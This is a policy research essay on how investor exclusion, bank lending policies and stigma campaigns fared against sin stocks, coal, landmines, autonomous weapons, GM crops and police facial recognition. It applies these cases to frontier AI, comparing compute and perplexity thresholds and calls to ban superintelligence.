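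Even a very small rise in the cost of capital might lead a company to drop a very small product, because investors exclude the whole company and so raise the cost of all its capital. For a company worth $10 billion, a rise of one basis point costs $1 million a year. The company might give up a product that earns less than that, but it would not give up its main business. This fits the pattern among weapons makers, which were readier to renounce mines or cluster munitions when they earned little from them.

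Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their prediction on companies that entered or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. But the largest fund that follows the index held only about $12 billion in 2021, in a $50 trillion market. So the test supports the claim that exclusion has little effect when it involves little money, but it doesn't show what would happen if half the market refused to invest.

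### Sin stocks

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found a difference in returns hundreds of times larger. It studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions owned about 23 percent of these companies' shares, compared with 28 percent for similar companies in other industries. The gap in ownership came from pension funds, universities and other institutions that have to answer to the public. Mutual funds and hedge funds held as much as usual.

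Hong and Kacperczyk calculated the return from buying sin stocks and betting against comparable stocks from 1965 to 2006. They found a gain of 0.26 percent a month after adjusting for four common influences on share returns. A second method, which controlled for each company's characteristics, gave 0.29 percent a month, or about 3.5 percent a year. Without tobacco, the figure was 2.5 percent a year. Sin stocks were also 15 to 20 percent cheaper than others relative to measures such as book value, which implies an extra return of about 2 percent a year. (In the example above, a price of $83 instead of $100 would raise the return from 10 to 12 percent.) In Canada and seven European markets, the difference in returns was again about 2.5 percent a year, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

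Exclusion probably did not cause all of this. Some form of social screening covered about 12 percent of professionally managed American money in 2001. Even if sin stocks had been a tenth of the market and uncorrelated with the rest, the formula would give an effect of only about 8 basis points a year for that much screening. Either real investors are much slower to buy shunned shares than the formula assumes, or something else was raising the returns. Hong and Kacperczyk think both neglect and lawsuits contributed. Tobacco companies faced enormous legal claims until they settled with American states in 1997, and shareholders expect higher returns for bearing that kind of risk. Public disapproval probably also made the lawsuits more likely, so legal risk isn't an entirely separate cause.

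The high returns could also have been luck, if the companies' profits were better than expected. Hong and Kacperczyk left out tobacco partly for this reason, but they concede that gambling companies may have been lucky as well. Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*. They report that the difference in returns did not shrink, although such differences usually do after researchers publish them. This makes luck a less likely explanation.

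A higher cost of capital did not close these industries. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies relied more on debt than similar companies did, which they attribute to lenders being less visible to the public than shareholders. They did not measure whether the companies produced less. They also discuss a 1999 study that found the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa had little effect on the value of companies that did business there. The boycott was very visible, but South Africa was a small part of those companies' business.

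### Banks and coal

*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studies coal because refusing finance should work there if it works in any industry. Coal mines and coal-fired power plants are expensive to build, take decades to pay off, and depend heavily on borrowed money. Lenders are also harder to replace than shareholders, because a bank that has lent to a company for years knows its managers, its accounts and what its assets are worth, and a new bank has to learn all this first.

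Green and Vallee collected 126 policy statements on coal that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021, and scored each bank by the share of possible coal deals its policy ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG, which refused only new coal power plants and one type of mine, scored 0.14. Barclays, which was also phasing out loans to companies that earned much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93. Green and Vallee then identified the banks that financed each coal company from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, and classed a company as highly exposed if those banks later adopted strict policies. They compared companies in the same country and year and adjusted for size, so a national climate law or a general slump in coal can't easily explain the results.

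A company with one standard deviation more exposure (roughly the typical difference between companies) raised about 20 percent less debt a year. Green and Vallee found no sign that it made up the shortfall by borrowing from new banks or issuing shares. Borrowing fell most among small companies and those that did little besides coal. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41 percent more likely to retire in any given year. Whitehaven Coal's finance chief said in 2020 that its banking relationships were strong, but by 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

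These results measure how much companies borrowed, not the interest rates they paid. For a company that can't get a loan at all, the rates on other companies' loans understate the problem. But loan spreads, the margin lenders charge above a benchmark interest rate, also rose by 65 percent for coal producers, according to a 2021 study cited in *Shifting Tides* (Banerjee, 2024). Some of that rise probably reflects lenders' fear that coal assets will lose their value, a fear they would have had without any exclusion policy.

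Green and Vallee's comparison is the strongest evidence that refusing finance can change what an industry does. But five banks account for 88 percent of the weight in their main estimate, so it would be too high if those banks' customers had been shrinking for some other reason. Green and Vallee checked for this and found that the more exposed companies had not been borrowing less before the policies began.

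The effect on the whole industry was modest. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of emissions by 2021, without subtracting emissions from the replacement electricity. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigaton. World coal production was still growing. The banks' policies seem to have caused some plants to close early without stopping other companies from mining and burning more coal.

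Other attempts to cut off loans have failed. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, which is coal mining that blasts away the tops of mountains, and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. They suspect that banks announced the policies under pressure and to look greener. Green and Vallee also discuss Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department program that affected some companies' access to bank loans. Those companies found new lenders because the program touched only a few banks. By contrast, the banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt. Wide participation therefore matters for loans as well as for shares. But the coal policies, many of them weak, had an effect that the formula for shares would predict only after well over 80 percent of investors had left.

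Investor exclusion may also shift harmful activity to new owners without reducing it. Green and Vallee cite research on industrial pollution which found that companies under pressure from investors sold their dirty plants, and that the plants polluted just as much under their new owners. The result was much the same when Hanwha transferred its cluster munition work to a separate company.

### Exclusions by Norway's state pension fund

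Norway's fund owned about 1.3 percent of the world's listed shares in 2017, so its exclusions show what one very large investor can do on its own. It excluded companies for their products, such as tobacco, or for their conduct, such as corruption or environmental damage, and usually published detailed reasons. It tended to sell its shares before announcing an exclusion, so researchers can partly separate the effect of the sale from the effect of the public criticism.

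*Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) compared excluded companies' share price movements with those predicted from the wider market. By the day of the announcement, the average excluded company had lost 1.10 percent, or $65 million. Five days later the loss was 1.75 percent, or $185 million, but it disappeared within two working weeks of the announcement. Prices had also dipped about 20 working days before the announcement, probably while the fund was selling, and recovered within ten working days.

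The likely reason is a change of owners. After an exclusion, pension funds and endowments reduced their holdings, while index funds and funds that invest mainly for income increased theirs. Atta-Darkua found no significant price reaction when the fund announced that it was allowing a company back in, which suggests that the loss of one large shareholder had not itself been holding the price down. Two earlier studies of the fund also found no significant effect from its exclusions.

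Berle, He and Ødegaard (2024), in *The expected returns of ESG excluded stocks*, found that excluded companies later outperformed by about 5 percent after adjusting for risk. This would support Hong and Kacperczyk if exclusion had caused the higher returns, since a higher return for shareholders is a higher cost of capital for the company. But the cause was probably something else, because share prices were rising when the fund sold, and exclusion should have made them fall. In a later version, Ødegaard and his co-authors (2025) looked for a causal link between the fund's actions and the returns but did not find one. Banerjee also cites an earlier finding by the same team that 37 percent of 151 excluded companies had raised capital while they were excluded.

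It is less clear whether the companies changed their conduct. Ødegaard and his co-authors report that only 14 percent changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion. But Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, studied 156 companies that the fund excluded between 2000 and 2019 and found lower carbon emissions relative to size afterwards, especially after 2015 and in countries where people worry more about the climate. Both findings can be true, because a company can cut its emissions without giving up the tobacco or coal that got it excluded. Many companies were also cutting emissions after 2015 without pressure from the fund. Chowdhury and colleagues controlled for differences between industries, but that may not remove the whole trend.

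They also found that excluded companies invested more in both equipment and research after exclusion. If exclusion had made capital noticeably more expensive, we would expect them to have invested less. So if the fund changed these companies' behavior, it probably wasn't by raising their cost of capital.

### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors who want to change a company to buy its shares and vote. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business interview *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk points out that the people who buy the excluders' shares are the least likely to care about the harm, so selling takes votes away from the company's critics. Voting also takes far fewer people, because shareholders can often replace a company's management without owning a majority of its shares, whereas raising its cost of capital by a percentage point would require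 more than four fifths of all investors to exclude it.

In a 2020 paper summarized by Chowdhury and colleagues, Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made a more general case for voting. They accept that selling shares lowers a company's value and that some managers will respond by adopting cleaner methods, but argue that purely selfish investors then buy more of the cheaper shares, which cancels part of the pressure. A vote avoids this problem because the losing side has to accept the result. It also costs most voters little, since someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses very little if one of them gives up a profitable but harmful product.

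The argument for keeping shares in order to vote holds only where investors can win votes. State-owned arms makers such as Tomer and Belma have no private shareholders, and in some private companies the founders control most of the votes. Most of the evidence for engagement also concerns milder changes than closing a product line. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, cite two studies in which companies' ESG ratings improved after shareholders pressed them. An investor who stays also goes on collecting the profits, which makes it harder to tell the public that the business is shameful.

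Defenders of exclusion can accept the arithmetic about share prices and reply that exclusion is meant to shame companies. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a "naming and shaming effect", and some of the Norwegian evidence supports it. Atta-Darkua found that when the fund kept companies that its ethics council had recommended excluding, they lost about as much value as the companies it dropped, so the published accusation seems to have mattered more than the sale. Banerjee similarly found that the fund's announcements lowered prices more than its sales did. Share prices of other companies in the same industry also fell, although they might have risen if the fund had moved its money to those companies. Banerjee attributes this fall to a stigma on the whole industry.

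These effects also faded. The quick recovery suggests that investors expected little lasting damage, since a company's share price should have stayed low if they had expected shame to drive away many customers or employees. Share prices are less informative when the condemned product is a tiny part of the business, because neither the shame nor a decision to drop the product would move the price much. Singapore Technologies Engineering, which gave up cluster munitions after repeated questions from investors, seems to be an example.

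Asking questions is closer to voting than to selling, though companies may take the questions more seriously if they think the investor might sell. Besides excluding some companies, Norway's fund announced in February 2023 that it would vote against directors at 80 companies that had failed to set or meet environmental and social targets. Once an investor has sold its shares, it can no longer vote or threaten to sell.

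## What happened when campaigns targeted technologies with large civilian uses?

Campaigns against autonomous weapons, genetically modified crops and police facial recognition each persuaded some companies or countries to hold back. Europe grows almost no genetically modified crops, and Amazon and Microsoft have refused for years to sell facial recognition to American police departments. But others carried on, and all three technologies are more common today than when the campaigns began. These cases resemble AI more than landmines do, because many buyers want the underlying technology for ordinary purposes.

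### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, picks and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition modelled on the earlier weapons campaigns, launched in 2013 to ban such weapons before armies had them. It has grown to nearly two hundred organizations but has not yet secured a treaty.

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) argue in *When stigmatization does not work* that strong stigmatization worked against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers but has been counterproductive against autonomous weapons. They blame the complexity of these weapons and their popular image, not the newness of the technology. The laser case suggests they are right about newness, since governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them.

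Autonomy is a feature that many weapons have to some degree, unlike a mine, which is a particular object. Israel's Harpy drone finds and destroys radars without an operator choosing each one, and some air defense batteries can shoot down missiles on their own. Campaigners and their allies have disagreed about whether "killer robots" include weapons that attack only equipment, whether any exist yet, and whether a weapon needs AI to count as one. In 2017 and 2018, Russia and China both used this uncertainty to argue against moving quickly to a ban.

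The press made the problem worse by illustrating its stories with pictures from *The Terminator*, although campaigners asked it not to. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, could reply in 2020 that anyone would oppose machines like the Terminator, but that the world was not on its way to building them.

Civilian uses gave opponents of restrictions on autonomous weapons another argument that defenders of landmines never had. The United States said at talks in 2018 that the technology behind driverless cars and better medical diagnosis could also make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. China warned against drawing any early conclusion that might impede AI development.

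Solovyeva and Hynek show how opponents used the confusion, but not that it caused the campaign to fail. They could not compare it with a more careful campaign against the same weapons, and a government that wants a weapon will find some objection to a ban regardless. A test described on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, found that the "killer robots" label had little effect on public opinion in either direction, though diplomats may react differently.

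In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This agreement offers a better test of whether the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, because if it had been, negotiations should have followed. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to start them at a review conference in Geneva that November. Brazil and six other countries proposed doing so, and midway through the conference week Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced wide support for binding rules.

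The convention decides by consensus, however. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives much the same account of the outcome.

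The campaign and its allies reply that the problem is the consensus rule, not their message. UN votes give this view some support. According to Human Rights Watch, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly passed a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The committee vote in 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)), and Stop Killer Robots counts 163 supporters for the latest resolution. But the United States voted against in 2025 after voting in favor in 2023 and 2024, and Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start.

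The landmine campaign met the same obstacle in this convention in 1996, and got its treaty only after Canada moved the talks elsewhere. So the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons doesn't yet prove that stigma can't work against them. But the convention did ban blinding lasers under the consensus rule, which suggests that the rule matters most when a powerful country wants the weapon. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably leave out both Russia and the United States, and would depend on stigma to influence them. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a less ambitious debate among experts, aimed at the minimum that all sides could accept. Governments have held similar discussions in Geneva for more than a decade without producing any rules.

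The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons has had some success with companies. By 2022, 247 organizations, including Google DeepMind, had pledged not to take part in making such weapons. Few of the signatories were arms makers, so most gave up little. Google's published AI principles had included a promise not to develop weapons, but the company removed it in February 2025.

The leading military powers kept developing autonomous weapons. Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, wrote in 2018 that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom were still funding development. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine and several other wars. Many military drones still have human pilots, though, and activists cited by the Associated Press say that armed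 drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few instances but not widely. Their limited use could reflect technical limits or commanders' caution as easily as stigma. Stop Killer Robots itself complains in a report that states and companies have developed and used these weapons "with minimal constraint".

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have altered or inserted, most often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or resists insects. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. European consumers, many of whom had lost trust in food regulators during the mad cow disease crisis, soon rejected them. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and in July 1999 Deutsche Bank (1999) told investors that Nestlé, Unilever and others had banned GM ingredients from their recipes.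 The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

Timothy Ramey, an analyst at the bank, had already advised clients to sell shares in seed companies. In the report *GMOs are dead*, quoted in edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*, he argued that GM crops were good science but had become a liability, and compared them to nuclear power. The bank expected a two-tier market, with GM maize and soybeans selling at a discount, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sell GM shares, warns major bank* (1999).

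Ramey objected to the likely profits rather than the product, so this was not investor exclusion. It is still a useful test, because a forecast of lower profits gives every investor a reason to sell, including those who don't care about ethics. Shares in Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, fell by about a quarter, from $51 in May to just over $38, according to IATP, an American farm policy institute. Another Deutsche Bank analyst said the stock market was valuing Monsanto's agricultural chemicals business at nothing. Low crop prices contributed to the fall as well as consumer rejection, and Ramey thought higher yields would push crop prices lower still.

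Several companies retreated. Novartis considered leaving plant biotechnology, according to Noisette (1999), and in 2000 it combined its farm business with AstraZeneca's to form a separate company, Syngenta. Aventis announced in November 2000 that it would sell its $2.7 billion crop business. An article reposted by GMWatch (2000), a campaign site, blamed consumer fears and weak crop markets. But Bayer bought the Aventis business and kept it going. Volkers reports that DuPont had agreed in March 1999 to pay about $7.7 billion for the 80 percent it didn't already own of Pioneer Hi-Bred, then the world's largest maize seed company. DuPont had therefore already committed itself to the industry when Ramey was telling clients to sell Pioneer.

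Farmers kept planting more GM crops. Ramey put the 1999 area at about 84 million acres and doubted a forecast of more than 140 million for 2001, a rise of two thirds. ISAAA, an industry-backed group that counts GM acreage somewhat more broadly, recorded a rise of only about a third over those two years, from 99 million to 130 million acres. Ramey was partly right, since the crops spread more slowly than forecast. But by 2025 they covered a record 534 million acres, more than six times Ramey's figure for 1999 (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*).

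Most of this land is in the Americas. The figures below come from the data firm AgbioInvestor, some as reported in Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* and by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops. The European figure is calculated from the growth reported in AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025).

| Place, 2024 | Million acres | Share of world area |
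|---|---|---|
| United States | 186 | 36% |
| Brazil | 168 | 32% |
| Argentina | 59 | 11% |
| Canada | 29 | 6% |
| Europe | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| World | 518 | 100% |

Inf'OGM thinks genetically modified (GM) crops have stalled, because the area planted grew by only 12 percent in the six years to 2024 and few new countries have allowed planting. Part of the slowdown is due to saturation. In Argentina, for example, all soybeans and cotton and 99 percent of maize are already genetically modified, according to OFI Magazine. But the small number of new countries is what we would expect if stigma had limited the technology's spread. That limit may be weakening, since China's GM area grew by 79 percent in 2025.

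Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops had a lasting effect where buyers could refuse the crop. Monsanto withdrew its GM potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers turned them down. In 2004 it shelved a nearly approved GM wheat because customers in Europe and Japan said they would not buy it. No country grew GM wheat commercially until Argentina did in the 2020s, so resistance probably delayed the crop by well over a decade. GM soybeans and maize were harder to stop because most of the harvest becomes animal feed, oil or fuel, which shoppers rarely see. Consumer opposition kept GM soybeans out of Europe's fields, but Europe still imports large amounts of them from Brazil and Argentina to feed its livestock.

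Investors who stayed away also missed a large profit. In April 2003 the research firm Innovest gave Monsanto its lowest rating and predicted that its shares would do worse than the market, according to *Risky Monsanto business strategy, investors urged caution* (2003). By 2008 the shares had risen more than tenfold. An investor who sells because a technology looks unprofitable will come back when it makes money, so pressure from such investors can disappear quickly.

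### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces. People use it to unlock phones and pass through airports, and police use it to identify suspects. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested related software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Products from IBM, Microsoft and a Chinese company misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. The same year the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on photographs of members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 members to mugshots.

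In May 2019, some Amazon shareholders proposed that the company stop selling Rekognition to governments unless its board found that the sales did not threaten civil rights. The proposal won only 2.4 percent of the vote, while a milder one calling for an independent study won about 27 percent. The companies changed course a year later, within three weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, when protests against racist policing had spread across the United States.

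| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition | Kept that policy, but in 2023 won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until Congress passed a law | Kept the ban, and in 2024 added a similar one to its terms for OpenAI models |

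All three policies outlasted the protests, which is evidence against the idea that shame produces only brief gestures. But what the policies rule out depends heavily on their wording. IBM said its British contract did not break its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not serve mass surveillance. Amazon's pause covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition to search images for weapons, nudity and other identifying information, and Amazon denied having relaxed the pause.

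The companies gave up very little. Microsoft said it had not sold facial recognition technology to American police departments. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. But the office stopped using Rekognition when the pause began, so the policy affected at least one police force.

Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus already supplied most of the police market, so smaller vendors did not have to take it over. Detroit police were using DataWorks Plus in January 2020 when they arrested Robert Williams, in one of the first known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The newest competitor, Clearview AI, matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet. It claimed 600 law enforcement customers in January 2020 and 2,400 by August. The pauses probably explain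 little of that growth, since Clearview was already expanding quickly and offered a much larger database than Amazon. By 2023, American police had run nearly a million Clearview searches, according to its chief executive.

The withdrawal of three famous companies did not noticeably reduce police use of facial recognition, and it may have left the market to companies that cared less about their public image. Laws had more effect, though some didn't last. San Francisco banned use by its police and other city agencies in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Virginia and New Orleans imposed tight restrictions, then loosened them in 2022, when concern about crime had risen. Reputational pressure had failed to stop Clearview, but in a 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

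### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, the organizations that stopped could usually do so at little cost. Nestlé could buy other ingredients, Aventis and Novartis earned most of their money from medicines, and Amazon's police sales were tiny. Companies that depended on the product, such as Monsanto and Clearview, carried on. Weapons makers followed the same pattern. Motorola stopped supplying parts for landmines, but the main contractor refused to stop.

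Companies selling these technologies had customers who wanted them and governments that allowed them. Farmers wanted easier weed control and police wanted to identify suspects, and neither group had much reason to fear public disapproval. Campaigners did best when they targeted a particular use and the buyer had an alternative, as with GM wheat. They had much less success in reducing overall use of the technology. Replacing a company that withdraws may be harder in AI, since few companies can train the most capable models.

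Three cases can't establish that campaigns against civilian technologies always fail, especially since they were chosen for their resemblance to AI and not at random. Technologies that opponents stopped early are also easy to overlook, because they never grew into industries. For example, scientists have largely stayed away from cloning human beings, although they have cloned many other mammals. Nuclear power, Ramey's own comparison, also suggests that campaigns can succeed. *GMOs are dead* called nuclear power scientifically sound, like GMOs, but noted that "no one is building new nuclear plants today" (quoted in Multinational Monitor, 2000). American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after 1978. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were important reasons, but public opposition also contributed by lengthening construction and licensing.

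None of the three campaigns fully tested investor exclusion. The investors who sold shares in GM companies were worried about profits, Amazon's shareholders voted against stopping sales, and the campaign against autonomous weapons has worked mainly through governments. In coal, banks that had supplied much of the industry's credit refused new loans, and some power plants closed early. We also don't know how far these technologies would have spread without any opposition. The case of GM wheat suggests that some products might have spread considerably further, even though total use of GM crops kept growing.

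## Does frontier AI share the features that made these weapons easy to condemn?

Frontier AI lacks most of the features that helped campaigners stigmatize mines and cluster munitions. It has large civilian benefits, few victims can be linked to its dangerous capabilities, and those capabilities are not a separate product that a company could give up. But only a few companies lead the field, they depend on scarce chips, and several of their own leaders warn of disaster.

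| Feature | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object with a clear definition | Yes, by what sets it off | Mostly, by the number, weight and features of the submunitions | No, a model is a file whose abilities emerge in testing |
| Visible victims | Many, often years after a war | Many, including people who pick up duds | Few so far from dangerous capabilities |
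| Military value | Disputed, low for most armies in the 1990s | Higher, especially against spread-out troops and guns | High, and governments expect it to grow |
| Available substitutes | Vehicle mines, sensors, mines that a soldier sets off | Guided rockets with a single warhead | Weaker models for many tasks, nothing for a buyer who wants the best |
| Share of the maker's revenue | Tiny for parts suppliers, larger for specialists | Small for Textron | Nearly all for OpenAI and Anthropic, less for Google and Meta |
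| Number of buyers | A few dozen armies | A few dozen armies | Companies, governments and much of the public |
| Ease of checking | Remains reveal use, but production is harder to see | The same | Anyone can test a public model, but training and internal use are hidden |
| Civilian benefit | None | None | Large |

Revenue and civilian benefit probably matter most. Nearly all the companies that renounced mines, cluster munitions or police facial recognition were giving up a sideline, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up their business. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive without the most capable models, as Textron survived without its cluster bomb. But they are building those models into their main products, so they are unlikely to see the models as a sideline.

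Unless a campaign against frontier AI can separate the technology's dangers from its benefits, it has to ask doctors, teachers and programmers to give up those benefits, which the landmine campaign never had to do.

Campaigners against frontier AI also have less visible harm to show people. Landmine campaigners could point to amputees, and Landmine Monitor still records thousands of casualties a year. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research center CISAC, argues that AI is more like a nuclear winter than a nuclear attack, with uncertain effects that spread through many systems. Its examples of present harm are disinformation, polarization and fake media, which don't depend on the capabilities that could cause mass harm. A ban doesn't strictly require victims, since governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them. But the harm from those lasers was easy to picture,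 and few armies thought they needed them.

The French Center for AI Safety's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. It left out the word "extinction" because including it would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. It referred instead to losing "meaningful human control", and more than 200 prominent people signed. This was probably a good choice for a diplomatic appeal, but loss of control is an abstract basis for stigma.

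### Why a developer cannot just drop the dangerous part

An engineer with a drawing of a weapon can usually tell whether the Mine Ban Treaty covers it, because the treaty defines the weapons it bans by what makes them explode. The cluster munition convention is harder to apply, but an engineer can still count and weigh the submunitions. Textron's board knew exactly which production line it was closing, and the company kept making helicopters.

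A frontier model has no such line. In pretraining, the developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods mostly draw on the intelligence that pretraining produces, although from a distance this may look like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each ability.

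The same AI skill can serve good and bad purposes. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to break in. A model that can explain why a cell culture died may help a student or someone growing a pathogen. The ability to do AI research is even harder to isolate, because it requires programming, statistics and planning, which customers in many other fields also pay for.

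A developer can remove or block a capability by leaving certain documents out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse, screening users' requests, or stopping before the model gets any stronger. Leaving out detailed virology might weaken a model's help with pathogens without affecting most customers much. It would not work nearly as well for hacking or AI research, which draw on general skill more than on a particular set of documents. Refusals and screening leave the capability in place for the company itself and for anyone who steals the model or gets around the filter. Stopping early works, but customers don't get the improvements they wanted.

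The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by banning toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so industry can still use chlorine. The red lines call partly follows this approach by separating uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or launching nuclear weapons, from behaviors of the system itself, such as copying itself without permission. Condemning a use avoids most of the definition problem, but it does little about a system that acts without instructions or a capability that could do great harm the first time someone misuses it.

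### Can a number replace a definition?

Governments have tried to use the amount of computation used in training to identify which AI models need oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that such thresholds have become less useful because developers now get much of their progress from methods that the usual count leaves out, such as training on data generated by other models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, similarly observed that planned laws in the United States, Europe and China were largely based on the assumption that AI would become more capable mainly through more pretraining.

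On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and there are N pieces, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave the right piece a 50 percent chance every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both scales. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores, which use the logarithmic loss scale, started near 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and have since dropped below 0.8. The models first conversed fluently, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and later produced results on open mathematical problems.

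Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below agreed scores until they can better understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't name a first limit, anyone to check it, or a penalty for breaking it.

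An agreed numerical threshold would help a campaign considerably, because critics would only have to prove that a developer had broken its promise not to cross it, not that the model was dangerous. The measure used would still have to track how dangerous models are, and perplexity does so only partly.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objects that a limit on perplexity would leave developers time to find better training methods and push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz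 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a fixed limit, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace would have continued under the limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models. A real limit would probably slow progress less than this estimate suggests, because companies would put more effort into whatever it left unrestricted.

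Companies could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use this example to argue for outside auditors who can read a company's training code and data. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that progress would jump if the limit ended. They still support the proposal because even a temporary limit gains time and others can improve a flawed standard.

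No one knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. A company could stay above the limit and still produce a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, or it could stop at the limit when its model was fairly harmless.

The Pentagon's 1 percent limit on duds from cluster munitions had a similar weakness, since dud rates were often far higher in the field than in tests. Campaigners responded by getting nearly all cluster munitions banned. AI campaigners can't easily do the same, because a ban that broad would include the models people use at work. They may have to accept an imperfect numerical limit or condemn something narrower.

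### Superintelligence

The best-known narrower target is superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A signatory writing in Asia Times defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

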